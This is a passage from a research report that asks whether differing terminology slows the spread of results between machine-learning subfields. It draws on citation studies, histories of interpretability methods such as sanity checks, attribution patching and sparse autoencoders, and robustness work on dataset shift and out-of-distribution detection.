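Lucy and colleagues compared abstracts in six general journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, with abstracts from the same subfields in specialist venues. Most fields used less jargon in the general journals, and the drop was larger in computer science and engineering than in biology and medicine. Computer scientists can evidently write for outsiders when they expect to be read by them, but most machine learning papers appear at conferences where the expected readers are insiders.

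### Narrow topics or discouraged readers

*Specialized terminology limits the citability of scientific papers* (Martínez and Mammola, 2021), the best-known study of jargon and citations, examined 21,486 articles on cave research, a field that brings together geologists, zoologists, anthropologists and others. Martínez and Mammola compiled a list of about 1,500 specialist terms from glossaries and reviews, then calculated what share of each title and abstract those terms made up. Papers with a higher share received fewer citations. Kornei (2021), in *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?*, adds that none of the papers with more than 450 citations had jargon in the title.

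Martínez and Mammola advise authors to keep jargon out of titles and abstracts because these attract readers. Their advice assumes that jargon puts readers off. Noichl (2021), in *Jargon for Trouble*, found a similar pattern in 64,813 philosophy articles but was less sure of the reason. Noichl used the rarity of words in ordinary English as a stand-in for jargon. Among ten-year-old papers, which averaged 6.45 citations, those with plainer titles had about 0.9 more citations than those with more obscure titles.

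Noichl gives two explanations, which could both be true. One is that specialized papers interest fewer people and so get fewer citations, whatever words they use. The other is that readers give up at a difficult title and never read the paper. Noichl does not think the data can distinguish between them. The cave study has the same problem, since a paper about one kind of rock formation has both more jargon and fewer potential readers than a paper about caves in general.

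A reader suggested a third explanation, that researchers use jargon to make weak papers sound sophisticated. Noichl checked this against a ranking of philosophy journals and found that article titles in the top 20 journals used slightly rarer words than titles elsewhere, the opposite of what this explanation implies. Another reader objected that philosophers often give technical meanings to common words, such as "free" and "valid", which a count of rare words cannot detect.

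Papers and proposals with more jargon do not always do worse. Kornei reports on a 2019 study by David Markowitz of nearly 20,000 grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation, which found that proposals whose abstracts used fewer common words tended to win more money. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* tested common writing advice on abstracts from several disciplines and found that following about half of the recommendations, including those on brevity and clarity, was associated with significantly fewer citations.

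Longer abstracts may get more citations because they contain more of the words that people search for. *Title, abstract and keywords*, a guide for academic authors, recommends common terms because they make a paper more likely to appear in database searches. If this is how words affect citations, an author could keep their field's term and add the other field's term beside it.

### What groups gain from their own words

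In *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance*, Reagans, Burt and Liu (2026) watched jargon form in an experiment with 93 teams of five people. In each round, every member saw a set of abstract figures, and the team had to work out by text chat which figure they all had. Early messages described the figures at length, for example as having rabbit-like ears on a square head. By the end, teams were exchanging lists of labels like "priest, swimmer, kneeler". The median time per round fell from almost nine minutes at first to just over one minute by the fifteenth round, although only about a fifth of the teams got that far.

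Teams also invented different names for the same figure. Some called one figure a "priest" while others called it a "bowl" or a "tray", and they called another a "swimmer" or "YMCA". Each name worked well within the team that invented it but would have meant little to other teams. Reagans and colleagues measured jargon as the proportion of nouns, verbs and adjectives in a team's messages, and found that shared language improved accuracy more in teams that used more jargon. They randomly assigned who could talk to whom, but not how much jargon teams used, so the experiment does not prove that jargon caused the improvement.

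Vague language can also have benefits between groups. In a 2018 study, Peter McMahan and James Evans measured the ambiguity of words in academic abstracts and the citations among the papers that cited each article. Papers that cited more ambiguous articles were slightly less likely to split into clusters that mostly cited themselves. Perhaps an ambiguous term gives people with different ideas a reason to argue with each other. "Interpretability" may have done this for machine learning, even though survey writers dislike its many meanings.

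This result is consistent with the one on interdisciplinary impact. A word with a fixed technical meaning in one subfield is unambiguous to researchers in that subfield, and McMahan and Evans measured how connected the later papers were, not how many disciplines they came from.

### Interpretability research inside NLP

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) came closest to studying interpretability directly in *From Insights to Actions*. They examined whether interpretability research influences the rest of NLP. They collected every paper from two leading NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023, along with the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, 185,384 in total. They defined interpretability broadly, as any work that aims to better understand how NLP models behave or work internally.

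Most citations to interpretability papers appeared to come from outside the field. Interpretability papers also often lay on the shortest chain of citations between two other papers. By this measure, interpretability was the second most central topic at the two conferences, after large language models.

Mosbach and colleagues needed a topic for every paper to identify citations from outside interpretability research. The conferences supplied topics for their own papers, and a classifier predicted the rest from titles and abstracts. Its overall F1 score, which accounts for both missed papers and false alarms, was 0.61 out of 1. On two further sets of labelled papers, its accuracy was 78.1% and 87.8%. Because the classifier relies on the words in titles and abstracts, it could misclassify interpretability research that uses unfamiliar terms as outside work, and citations from that research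 would then look like transfer. Mosbach and colleagues also checked their findings using only papers with known topics, which reduces this concern.

Interpretability's share of outside citations was not unusual among NLP topics, which suggests that NLP researchers generally cite work on topics other than their own, rather than that interpretability work reaches them unusually well.

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of that group, 60% said interpretability gave them research ideas, and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can and cannot do. The typical respondent in the group used interpretability concepts "sometimes" in daily work. Nine of the 138 said interpretability did not affect their work. But the survey was voluntary, and people who found interpretability useless had little reason to answer. Mosbach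 and colleagues also advertised it through their own networks, on social media and on mailing lists.

In this study too, papers did not always use the findings they cited. Mosbach and colleagues read influential papers closely and found many new methods that depended heavily on interpretability findings, but the most influential papers on other topics tended to cite such findings without building on them.

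These results are good evidence that interpretability research was not cut off from the rest of NLP. They are weaker evidence about the split between NLP and mechanistic researchers, because Mosbach and colleagues' definition of interpretability covers both groups. A mechanistic paper's citation of an old probing paper would count as a citation within interpretability. The results also come from people who attend the same conferences and share many terms, so they don't show whether the split comes from different vocabulary or too little contact.

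### AI safety and AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Ethics researchers work on problems like discrimination and surveillance, and have often disagreed with safety researchers about which harms deserve attention. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on either subject from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one group.

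If the groups were about the same size and people chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%. The difference from 50% overstates the divide between the groups, because the labelling method produces part of that difference. Roytburg and Miller used lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords to label papers, and labelled authors according to their papers. Two people who write a paper together share its keywords, so they tend to get the same label.

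The keyword lists also separate terms that are close in meaning. "Explainability", "interpretability" and "AI transparency" are safety keywords, while plain "transparency" is an ethics keyword. A paper on explaining refused loans could count as safety research because it uses the word "explainability". Because the study uses vocabulary to define the groups, it cannot test whether differences in vocabulary keep them apart.

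Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both lists and so did not fit either group. The overall figure of 83.1% follows from the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) only if the calculation used just two groups, so it must have left these authors out or assigned each of them to one group.

Roytburg and Miller also write that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the groups, but their detailed results give this figure for authors. The 5% of authors with the most connections lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few well-connected people would therefore link the groups however the network was divided, so the figure tells us little about safety and ethics in particular.

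The evidence on co-authorship distance is also mixed. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were random. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were slightly more likely to be linked to a safety researcher than to each other. With chains of up to seven links, the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

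Co-authorship is a poor measure of transfer because a safety researcher can use a method from an ethics paper without meeting the people who wrote it. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because it shows active collaboration, and they accept that it misses influence through reading.

### How to isolate the effect of words

A direct test would compare methods that differ in name but not in substance. The proofs about attribution make this possible, because they identify calculations that always give the same scores. Researchers could:

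1. Find pairs of papers that present equivalent methods, one in the terms of the community that might borrow the method and one in other terms.
2. Match the papers on year, venue, early citations in their home community, and whether the authors released code.
3. Count how many co-authorship links separate the authors from the community that might borrow the method.
4. Record whether that community ran the method, compared its own work with it, or followed a warning about it, as well as whether it cited the paper.

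They could then fit a model such as:

log(expected uses) = a + b₁ × (distance in words) + b₂ × (distance in topic) + b₃ × (distance in co-authors)

If b₁ stays clearly negative when the other distances are included, differences in vocabulary probably slow transfer. If b₁ shrinks to about zero once co-authorship is included, the differences more likely result from the separation between subfields. The second result would be less conclusive, because people may collaborate less when they use different words, and controlling for collaboration would then hide part of the effect of vocabulary.

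Changes in citations over time offer another test. Suppose mechanistic researchers learn from a survey that "diagnostic classifier" is an older name for a probe. If their citations to papers with the old name then rise from 10 a year to 25, while citations to similar papers rise from 10 to 18, the survey's explanation may account for the extra 7. But surveys also make readers aware of papers, so a fairer comparison would be with papers that the same survey cites without explaining their terms.

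The cleanest design is an experiment that gives researchers a problem to solve and a collection of abstracts, one of which describes a useful method. The experimenters would randomly vary whether that abstract used the reader's own term, another community's term, or both. They would record who opened the paper, who judged it relevant and who used the method. They could also give some participants a colleague's recommendation, to compare the effect of terminology with the effect of personal contact.

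Such an experiment would need about 360 people for each version of the abstract to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in use from 30% to 40%. Giving each participant several problems would reduce that number.

In *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication* (2023), Guo, Chang and colleagues showed ten computer scientists abstracts from other fields, both in the original version and in one that a language model had rewritten for the reader's background. Readers preferred the rewritten version in 14 of 20 cases, including nine of ten for medicine. The study did not test whether readers went on to use what they read. The rewritten versions also added definitions and background, so the preference may not be due to the changed terms alone.

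The same team found that a field's vocabulary doesn't reliably predict which terms any one member knows. Eleven computer scientists rated how well they knew 956 terms from outside their field, and they all agreed on whether a term was familiar in only 19% of cases. An experiment on vocabulary should therefore ask participants which terms they already know, since a vision researcher who has read a lot of NLP may need no translation.

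## Results that one community had before another

If separate vocabularies slow transfer, one community should sometimes spend years looking for a result that another already has under a different name. In most of four apparent examples from interpretability, the newer community adopted the older result fairly soon after it had a use for it. All four are late transfers that somebody noticed, so we can't use them to judge results that never transferred.

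### Trying a method on an untrained network

A network with random weights has learned nothing. If a method gives much the same results for it as for a trained network, those results are poor evidence of what the trained network learned.

NLP researchers were comparing trained networks with random ones by May 2018. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) studied encoders, networks that turn a sentence into one list of numbers. It tested whether probes could read ten properties of the sentence, such as tense, from that list. One encoder had random weights, although it still received ready-made word vectors. Probes identified tense correctly 89.2% of the time with this encoder and 89.5% with one trained to translate English into French. They identified a word in the sentence 88.8% of the time with the random encoder and 58.3% with the trained one. The paper treated this mainly as a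 sign that the architecture suits language.

That September, Zhang and Bowman (2018) looked for the reason in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. Their untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind their best language model at tagging parts of speech, and 8 points behind at a finer-grained grammatical task. When they gave the probes only 1% of the labelled data, the untrained network fell behind every trained network, and even behind the rule of giving each word its most common tag. They suspected that probes with plenty of data were recognizing the neighbouring words and memorizing which tags went with them. Consistent with this, the untrained network preserved the identity of neighbouring words better than any trained one.

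*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) compared random encoders with two well-known trained ones on ten tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. The best random encoder averaged 1.7 points below InferSent, which needs expensive labelled data, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train.

The best-known version of the test comes from vision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (October 2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output, and checked whether its saliency maps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels, then compared their saliency maps with those of normally trained networks.

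Maps of the plain gradient changed when the model's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With integrated gradients, a bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

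Whether guided backpropagation passes sanity checks depends on the images. It passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label.

NLP and vision researchers had versions of this test within five months of each other. All three NLP papers cite a 2017 vision paper on untrained image networks, so part of the idea had already passed from vision to NLP. The vision researchers also did something new by comparing explanations, while the NLP researchers compared accuracy.

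It took longer for anyone to apply the test to sparse autoencoders on large language models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained autoencoders on the trained models, on three kinds of randomized model, and on a control that received fresh noise in place of each word. A language model then wrote a description of each of 100 features per autoencoder and used it to predict which highlighted words in other texts activated the feature.

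In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The features differed in a way the scores did not capture. In randomized models, features at every layer mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while in trained models they became less tied to single words in later layers. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, so it can get a high score without reflecting anything the model learned.

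Mechanistic researchers knew this test from the start. Heap and colleagues, who cite the vision paper but none of the three NLP papers, report that the Anthropic researchers who popularized sparse autoencoders in 2023 had run the comparison on a one-layer model, and that the scores had separated trained from random quite well. In the Pythia tests, too, the gap was wider in small models than in large ones. After the reassuring 2023 result, researchers had little reason to repeat the test. Vocabulary is a poor explanation for the apparent seven-year delay in the warning reaching them, and "random weights" means the same in every subfield anyway.

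The delay did have a cost. For a little over a year, several large projects used automated descriptions to assess their features without knowing how well a random model would score. After that the check spread quickly:

- *SAEBench* (2025) repeated it two months later on a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. Autoencoders for the trained model did better on most measures, but only slightly better on automated descriptions.
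- Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. In the version mentioned earlier, each direction could move at most about 37 degrees from its random start. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to a model's behaviour. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics chip, so cost was not much of an obstacle.
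- *PhysSAE* (2026) built the check into its method for studying networks that solve physics equations. A result counts only if it beats 95% of those from a comparison group of untrained networks and networks trained on other equations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) brought together the vision, NLP and autoencoder results. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it had not corrected for testing many locations at once. The paper warns that in AI this correction removes only the easy false positives. It misses effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those a random network produces.

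### Gradients that vanish

Integrated gradients appeared in 2017, partly to deal with gradients that fall to zero where a function is flat. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of an unfinished project at Anthropic, later introduced a shortcut with the weakness that integrated gradients was meant to address. Other papers date the post to 2022 or 2023.

Mechanistic researchers wanted a shortcut because their searches had become large. GPT-2 small, one of the smallest models they study, has 32,491 connections between components to test. For a 70-billion-parameter model reading 1,024 tokens, *AtP* counts 2.7 billion neurons to test, with each neuron counted once per token.

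Two corrections to the shortcut came out in March 2024. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) noted that its formula was "essentially identical" to gradient times input. They cited the 2017 work and borrowed its remedy of averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Five points were enough, so the corrected method took far less compute than testing every connection. The correction also fixed a problem specific to circuits. Researchers often measure a patch's effect by how far the model's output probabilities move from their normal values. With no patch, this distance is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero, and the uncorrected shortcut would give every connection a score of zero.

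Hanna and colleagues tested circuits on six tasks by feeding activations from a different prompt into everything outside the circuit. A good circuit should keep the model's behaviour intact. On the task of matching a verb to its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are", circuits found with the uncorrected shortcut failed completely until they had 1,000 connections. The corrected version did as well or better on all six tasks. It was better at picking out the few dozen connections that mattered most, though it did not consistently estimate the size of each effect more accurately.

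The flaw had been easy to miss because *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* judged attribution patching by how closely its circuits matched ones that researchers had already found. The method did well on this test, but a circuit can match most of a known one and still lack a connection it needs to work.

*AtP* instead solved the problem by recalculating attention exactly. Its review of related work does not mention integrated gradients and traces the shortcut to papers from 2016 and 2017 on pruning, the removal of unneeded parts of a network to make it faster. It also identified and addressed a second kind of error, which the literature on integrated gradients did not cover. Suppose a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the shortcut overestimates the indirect part by a quarter, the estimate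 is 5 − 5 = 0 and the component seems not to matter. The remedy is to block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates.

The delay was seven years counted from 2017, but most of that time passed before attribution patching existed and could be corrected. After it appeared, the correction took one or two years. Differing vocabulary explains little of the delay, since the new method had "attribution" in its name. Contact between the communities probably helped. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the three researchers who borrowed the remedy, was the NLP researcher who had complained in 2023 about missing citations, and their paper thanks Nanda for suggesting comparisons.

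As a result, some early circuits found with the shortcut probably lacked important parts. The problem partly remains. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line between the two inputs with a path that adjusts to the gradients, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes flagging the estimates most likely to be wrong and correcting only those.

### Copying activations to find causes

In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues used activation patching to study gender bias in language models. Suppose a model's score for "she" minus its score for "he" is 3 after "The nurse said that" and −1 after "The man said that". If copying one attention head's activation from the "man" run into the "nurse" run lowers the difference from 3 to 1, that head accounts for 2 of the 4 points that separate the prompts.

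Vig and colleagues called this causal mediation analysis, a name from statistics. *AtP* traces the idea to papers from 1992 and 2001. Also in 2020, Atticus Geiger and colleagues called it an "interchange intervention". A 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues on editing the facts stored in a model called its version "causal tracing", and mechanistic researchers settled on "activation patching". *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide that Nanda co-wrote, adds a fifth name, "resample ablation".

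Nanda's 2022 guide to the field credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) cites earlier work by Vig and colleagues and mentions two of the technique's other names. Yet two papers from April 2026, *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* and *Wired for Overconfidence*, cite only Meng and colleagues when they introduce the technique. Their sentences are almost identical, which suggests that researchers reuse citations along with stock descriptions of a method. A description with the later citation may therefore stay in use even after other papers correct the credit.

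Differing vocabulary is a more plausible explanation here than in the other histories. "Causal mediation analysis" and "activation patching" have no word in common, and someone who searched for one could easily miss the other. But the difference seems to have affected who got credit for the technique much more than whether people used it. Mechanistic researchers were using it within about two years, and Belinkov was an author of both the 2020 and 2022 papers. The 2022 paper also put the technique to a new use, deciding where in a model to edit a fact.

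Having five names for the method may also have made it harder to collect evidence about which variants are reliable. Zhang and Nanda found many variants in the literature and little agreement on how to choose between them. For example, a researcher can alter a prompt by swapping a word or by adding random noise, and this choice can affect the results.

### Sparse dictionaries

A dictionary, in this context, is a long list of directions. Dictionary learning finds directions that can rebuild each example *x*, itself a list of numbers, as a weighted sum of only a few of them, like the sum used earlier to define superposition. The weights are *z*₁ to *z*ₘ, and most of them are zero. Three communities used this idea on different data:

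- *Sparse word vectors.* NLP researchers rewrote the fixed vector for each word so that every position in the new list would stand for something a person could name, such as "food" or "past tense".
- *Concept extraction.* Vision researchers cut photographs of, say, zebras into pieces and recorded a layer's activations for each piece. They then looked for directions that many pieces shared, which might correspond to stripes or grass. The simplest version puts similar pieces into groups, so each piece uses only one direction.
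- *Sparse autoencoders.* Mechanistic researchers took the activations for a single token in context, and usually looked for many more directions than the layer has neurons.

A standard sparse autoencoder computes the *z* values with a small network. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|)

Here *x̂* is the reconstruction of *x*. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

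Sparse coding is much older than its use on language models. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to the patterns they do. In 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors, five years before the method became popular for language models. Vision researchers were extracting concepts automatically by 2019, and in 2023 a paper led by Thomas Fel showed that several of their methods were forms of dictionary learning.

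The closest precedent appeared in 2021, when Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to the internal activations of a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. Their paper, published at a workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, had both "dictionary learning" and "superposition" in its title, so anyone who searched for either term could have found it.

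Later researchers cited only some of this work. Heap and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field as well as the 2021 paper, but none of the research on sparse word vectors. Korznikov and colleagues describe two papers from 2023 as the pioneering work.

Differences in vocabulary can explain why mechanistic researchers might have missed the work on concept extraction, but not why they might have missed the NLP research, which used the same terms they did. Computing power and tools are a better explanation. Yun and colleagues read through examples by hand to see what each direction meant. The autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a 2-billion-parameter model had 73,728 directions each, far too many to interpret by hand. Automated descriptions became practical only around 2023, when language models were good enough to write them. NLP researchers' enthusiasm for analysing single word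 vectors was also short-lived, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, so a method developed for those vectors had fewer people to promote it.

The delay may have held back the use of k-sparse autoencoders on language models. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed this design in 2013. It keeps only the *k* largest *z* values and sets the rest to zero. Subramanian and colleagues used a variant of it for word vectors. The best-known autoencoders of 2023 used the penalty in the formula above instead, and the older design became popular for language models only in 2024, under the name "TopK".

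Korznikov and colleagues tested TopK, an old idea that NLP researchers had already tried, and three newer designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the others between 7% and 9%. The test did not include the 2023 design, so it does not measure how much researchers lost by starting with the penalty. Real activations may also behave differently from artificial ones.

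Later researchers scaled the method up to the largest language models and changed individual features to see how this affected the models' behaviour. Neither was possible with a fixed list of word vectors.

### How saliency reached NLP so quickly

Saliency maps moved from vision to NLP much faster. Simonyan and colleagues published theirs at the end of 2013, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list four papers from 2016 in which researchers borrowed such methods for text. NLP researchers clearly knew about these methods, though they used them only occasionally.

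The vocabularies did not match especially well. The title of one of the four papers, "Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP", contains neither "saliency" nor "attribution". The paper applies layer-wise relevance propagation, which had appeared in 2015 with image classifiers as the main example. Three of its five authors, Grégoire Montavon, Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek, had helped to invent the method, so they did not have to find it under an unfamiliar name.

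The method was also easy to adapt to text, requiring no new theory and little computing power. A text classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, so a researcher can score each number as if it were a pixel and add up the scores for each word. NLP researchers had an immediate use for the method because they already had neural classifiers whose decisions they could not explain.

Across the five histories, differences in vocabulary do not reliably predict how long the delay was. Saliency methods spread quickly between subfields under different names, while sparse autoencoders took years to be widely adopted even though NLP researchers had already published on them under the same name.

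| Result | Earlier work | Later work | Did the later work cite the earlier? | Likeliest reason for the delay | What the later work added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on random weights | NLP and vision, 2018 | Sparse autoencoders on large language models, 2025 | Vision yes, NLP no | No apparent need, after a reassuring test on a small model | Evidence that scores miss how abstract a feature is |
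| Correcting for vanishing gradients | Integrated gradients, 2017 | Corrected attribution patching, 2024 | One of the two corrections did | No need until attribution patching existed | A version for circuits, and a remedy for effects that cancel |
| Copying activations | Two papers, 2020 | Mechanistic interpretability, from 2022 | Often only a 2022 paper | Vocabulary, but for credit more than use | A way to choose where to edit facts |
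| Sparse dictionaries | Word vectors, 2018; concept extraction, 2019; transformers, 2021 | Sparse autoencoders, 2023 | In part | Computing power and tools | Much larger scale, automated descriptions and causal tests |
| Saliency for text | Vision, 2013 to 2015 | NLP, 2016 | Yes | Little delay: shared authors, low cost and an immediate use | Scores for words instead of pixels |

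## Robustness research: shared definitions and benchmarks

Robustness researchers have tried to overcome fragmentation by standardizing their terms and running each other's methods on the same tests. Standard terms helped them see that they were working on the same problem. Shared tests did more to change their opinions of particular methods. The results were often discouraging, because many specialized methods did little better than simple ones.

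### Dataset shift: definitions without a common test

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues proposed standard terms for distribution shift in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012). They found that researchers had called it "concept drift", "changing environments", "fracture points" and "contrast mining", among other names, which made papers hard to find. Some terms also had conflicting meanings. Several papers used "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs that leaves their relationship to the labels intact, while one used it for a change in that relationship. Nitesh Chawla co-wrote both that paper and the 2012 proposal.

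The proposal was to call the general problem "dataset shift" and to define its main types in probability notation. Here x is the input, y is the label, P is a probability in the training data, and Q is the same probability when the model is in use. For example, P(y|x) is the probability of a label given an input in the training data.

- *Dataset shift:* P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y).
- *Covariate shift:* P(x) ≠ Q(x), but P(y|x) = Q(y|x). This applies when the inputs cause the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour makes a transaction fraudulent.
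- *Prior probability shift:* P(y) ≠ Q(y), but P(x|y) = Q(x|y). This applies when the label causes the inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms.
- *Concept shift:* P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x), but P(x) = Q(x), when the inputs cause the label. When the label causes the inputs, P(x|y) ≠ Q(x|y), but P(y) = Q(y).

The type of shift determines how to correct for it. Suppose a medical test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and a model learns from a clinic where half the patients are ill. A positive result there means a 90% chance of illness. In a population where only 10% are ill, the chance is:

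(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

This is prior probability shift, because the test works as before. Anyone who knows the new rate of illness can correct the model with Bayes' rule. But P(y|x) has changed from 90% to 50%, so a researcher who calls any change in P(y|x) "concept drift" would use that term here and might retrain the model unnecessarily.

Covariate shift needs a different correction. Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, and older patients make up 20% of patients in training but 60% in use. The model's error rate rises from 8% to 14%. Developers can predict the new rate from the training data by weighting each error by Q(x) ÷ P(x), so that an error on an older patient counts three times and an error on a younger patient counts half.

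Some later researchers adopted the terms. *Shift Happens* (2021) credits Moreno-Torres and colleagues with its list of types, and *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) cites them for covariate shift and prior probability shift. The terms also appear in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021), which repeats the complaint about inconsistent terminology nine years after the attempt to standardize it. Credit scoring already had a name, "reject inference", for the problem of learning only from applicants whom a lender had accepted.

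Older names also remained in use. *SHIFT15M* (2021), which introduces a dataset of fashion images, uses "concept drift", the name that "concept shift" was meant to replace. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) lists "label shift", "target shift" and "global drift" as other names for prior probability shift.

The proposal's closing summary contradicts its main text on two definitions, so a reader who relied on the summary would learn different meanings for the terms. The main text defines prior probability shift as a change in P(y) with P(x|y) unchanged, but the summary has P(y|x) unchanged instead. If P(y) changes while P(y|x) stays the same, P(x) must also have changed, so the summary's definition describes a case of covariate shift. The main text also uses "dataset shift" for all types of shift, while the summary limits it to cases outside the other types.

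Later work found further gaps in the definitions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that some cases fit both covariate shift and prior probability shift, and adds a condition to separate them. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) says that researchers keep introducing new types of shift because practical problems require them. It also says that researchers sometimes cannot know in advance which of the two main types has occurred, even though models based on one or the other tend to give markedly different estimates.

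Precise definitions let researchers state what a method assumes, but finding out which method works best requires tests. Moreno-Torres and colleagues evidently saw this need. The *Publications* list of GVIS, a research group at the University of León, includes an undated companion paper on benchmarks and methods, and the subtitle of García Moreno-Torres's (2013) doctoral thesis, *Dataset shift in classification*, includes "terminology, benchmarks and methods". The later papers cited in this report that refer to the 2012 work do so for its definitions.

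### Five literatures on unfamiliar inputs

A food classifier should detect when an image, such as a selfie, doesn't show food. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) described five literatures on problems like this that had developed in isolation: anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and outlier detection. In the same month, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, 2021) made much the same point.

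Yang and colleagues separate the five problems with four questions:

- Is the unusual input a new kind of thing, or a familiar thing that looks different, such as a scratched machine part?
- Do the familiar inputs belong to one class or several?
- Must the system also classify the familiar inputs?
- Does the system receive all the data at once, or train first and meet new inputs later?

For image classification, open-set recognition and OOD detection match on all four questions, so the names are close to synonyms. Novelty detection matches the part of anomaly detection that looks for new classes, although novelty researchers tend to treat a new class as something to learn from, while anomaly researchers tend to treat it as a fault. Outlier detection differs more, because the system is given all the data at once.

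Two attempts to standardize terminology use "label shift" differently. Yang and colleagues' framework uses "semantic (label) shift" for changes that include the arrival of a new class, while research on dataset shift uses "label shift" for a change in the proportions of the same classes. A method that corrects for a higher rate of flu, for example, will not recognize a disease that was missing from the training data.

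In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) attribute some of the isolation between open-set recognition and OOD detection to their separate names. They say that the two pursue essentially the same goal, but that having two terminologies often makes the topics diverge "in a counterproductive way". Each group compared its methods only with its own. The groups also built their tests differently, so a shared name would not have made their scores comparable. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset, for example training on six digits and treating the other four as unknown, while OOD researchers trained on a whole dataset and took unfamiliar images from another one.

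### Running the methods together

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) implements 35 methods in one codebase and tests them on nine benchmarks. Four came from anomaly detection, three from open-set recognition, 22 from OOD detection, and six from research on uncertainty and data augmentation, which alters training images to make a model more reliable.

The main score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen familiar image as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing scores 50%. The simplest method in the table uses the classifier's highest probability for any class as the familiarity rating, so an image given 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox" is rated 0.7. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

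| Method | Original field | Open-set tests, average | CIFAR-10, similar unfamiliar images | CIFAR-100, very different images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | OOD detection | 83.9 | 86.9 | 77.6 |
| OpenMax | Open-set recognition | 80.6 | 85.8 | 63.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | OOD detection | 85.5 | 90.5 | 82.2 |
| Deep ensembles | Uncertainty | 86.1 | 90.6 | 80.7 |
| PixMix | Data augmentation | 84.1 | 93.1 | 85.5 |
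| DRÆM | Anomaly detection | 67.2 | 77.3 | 85.4 |

In the first column of scores, which covers open-set researchers' own tests, several methods from other fields did better than OpenMax, and so did the simplest baseline. Deep ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, had the highest average. DRÆM did poorly when the unfamiliar images differed only subtly from the familiar ones, but well when they looked very different, which is closer to its original task of finding visible defects.

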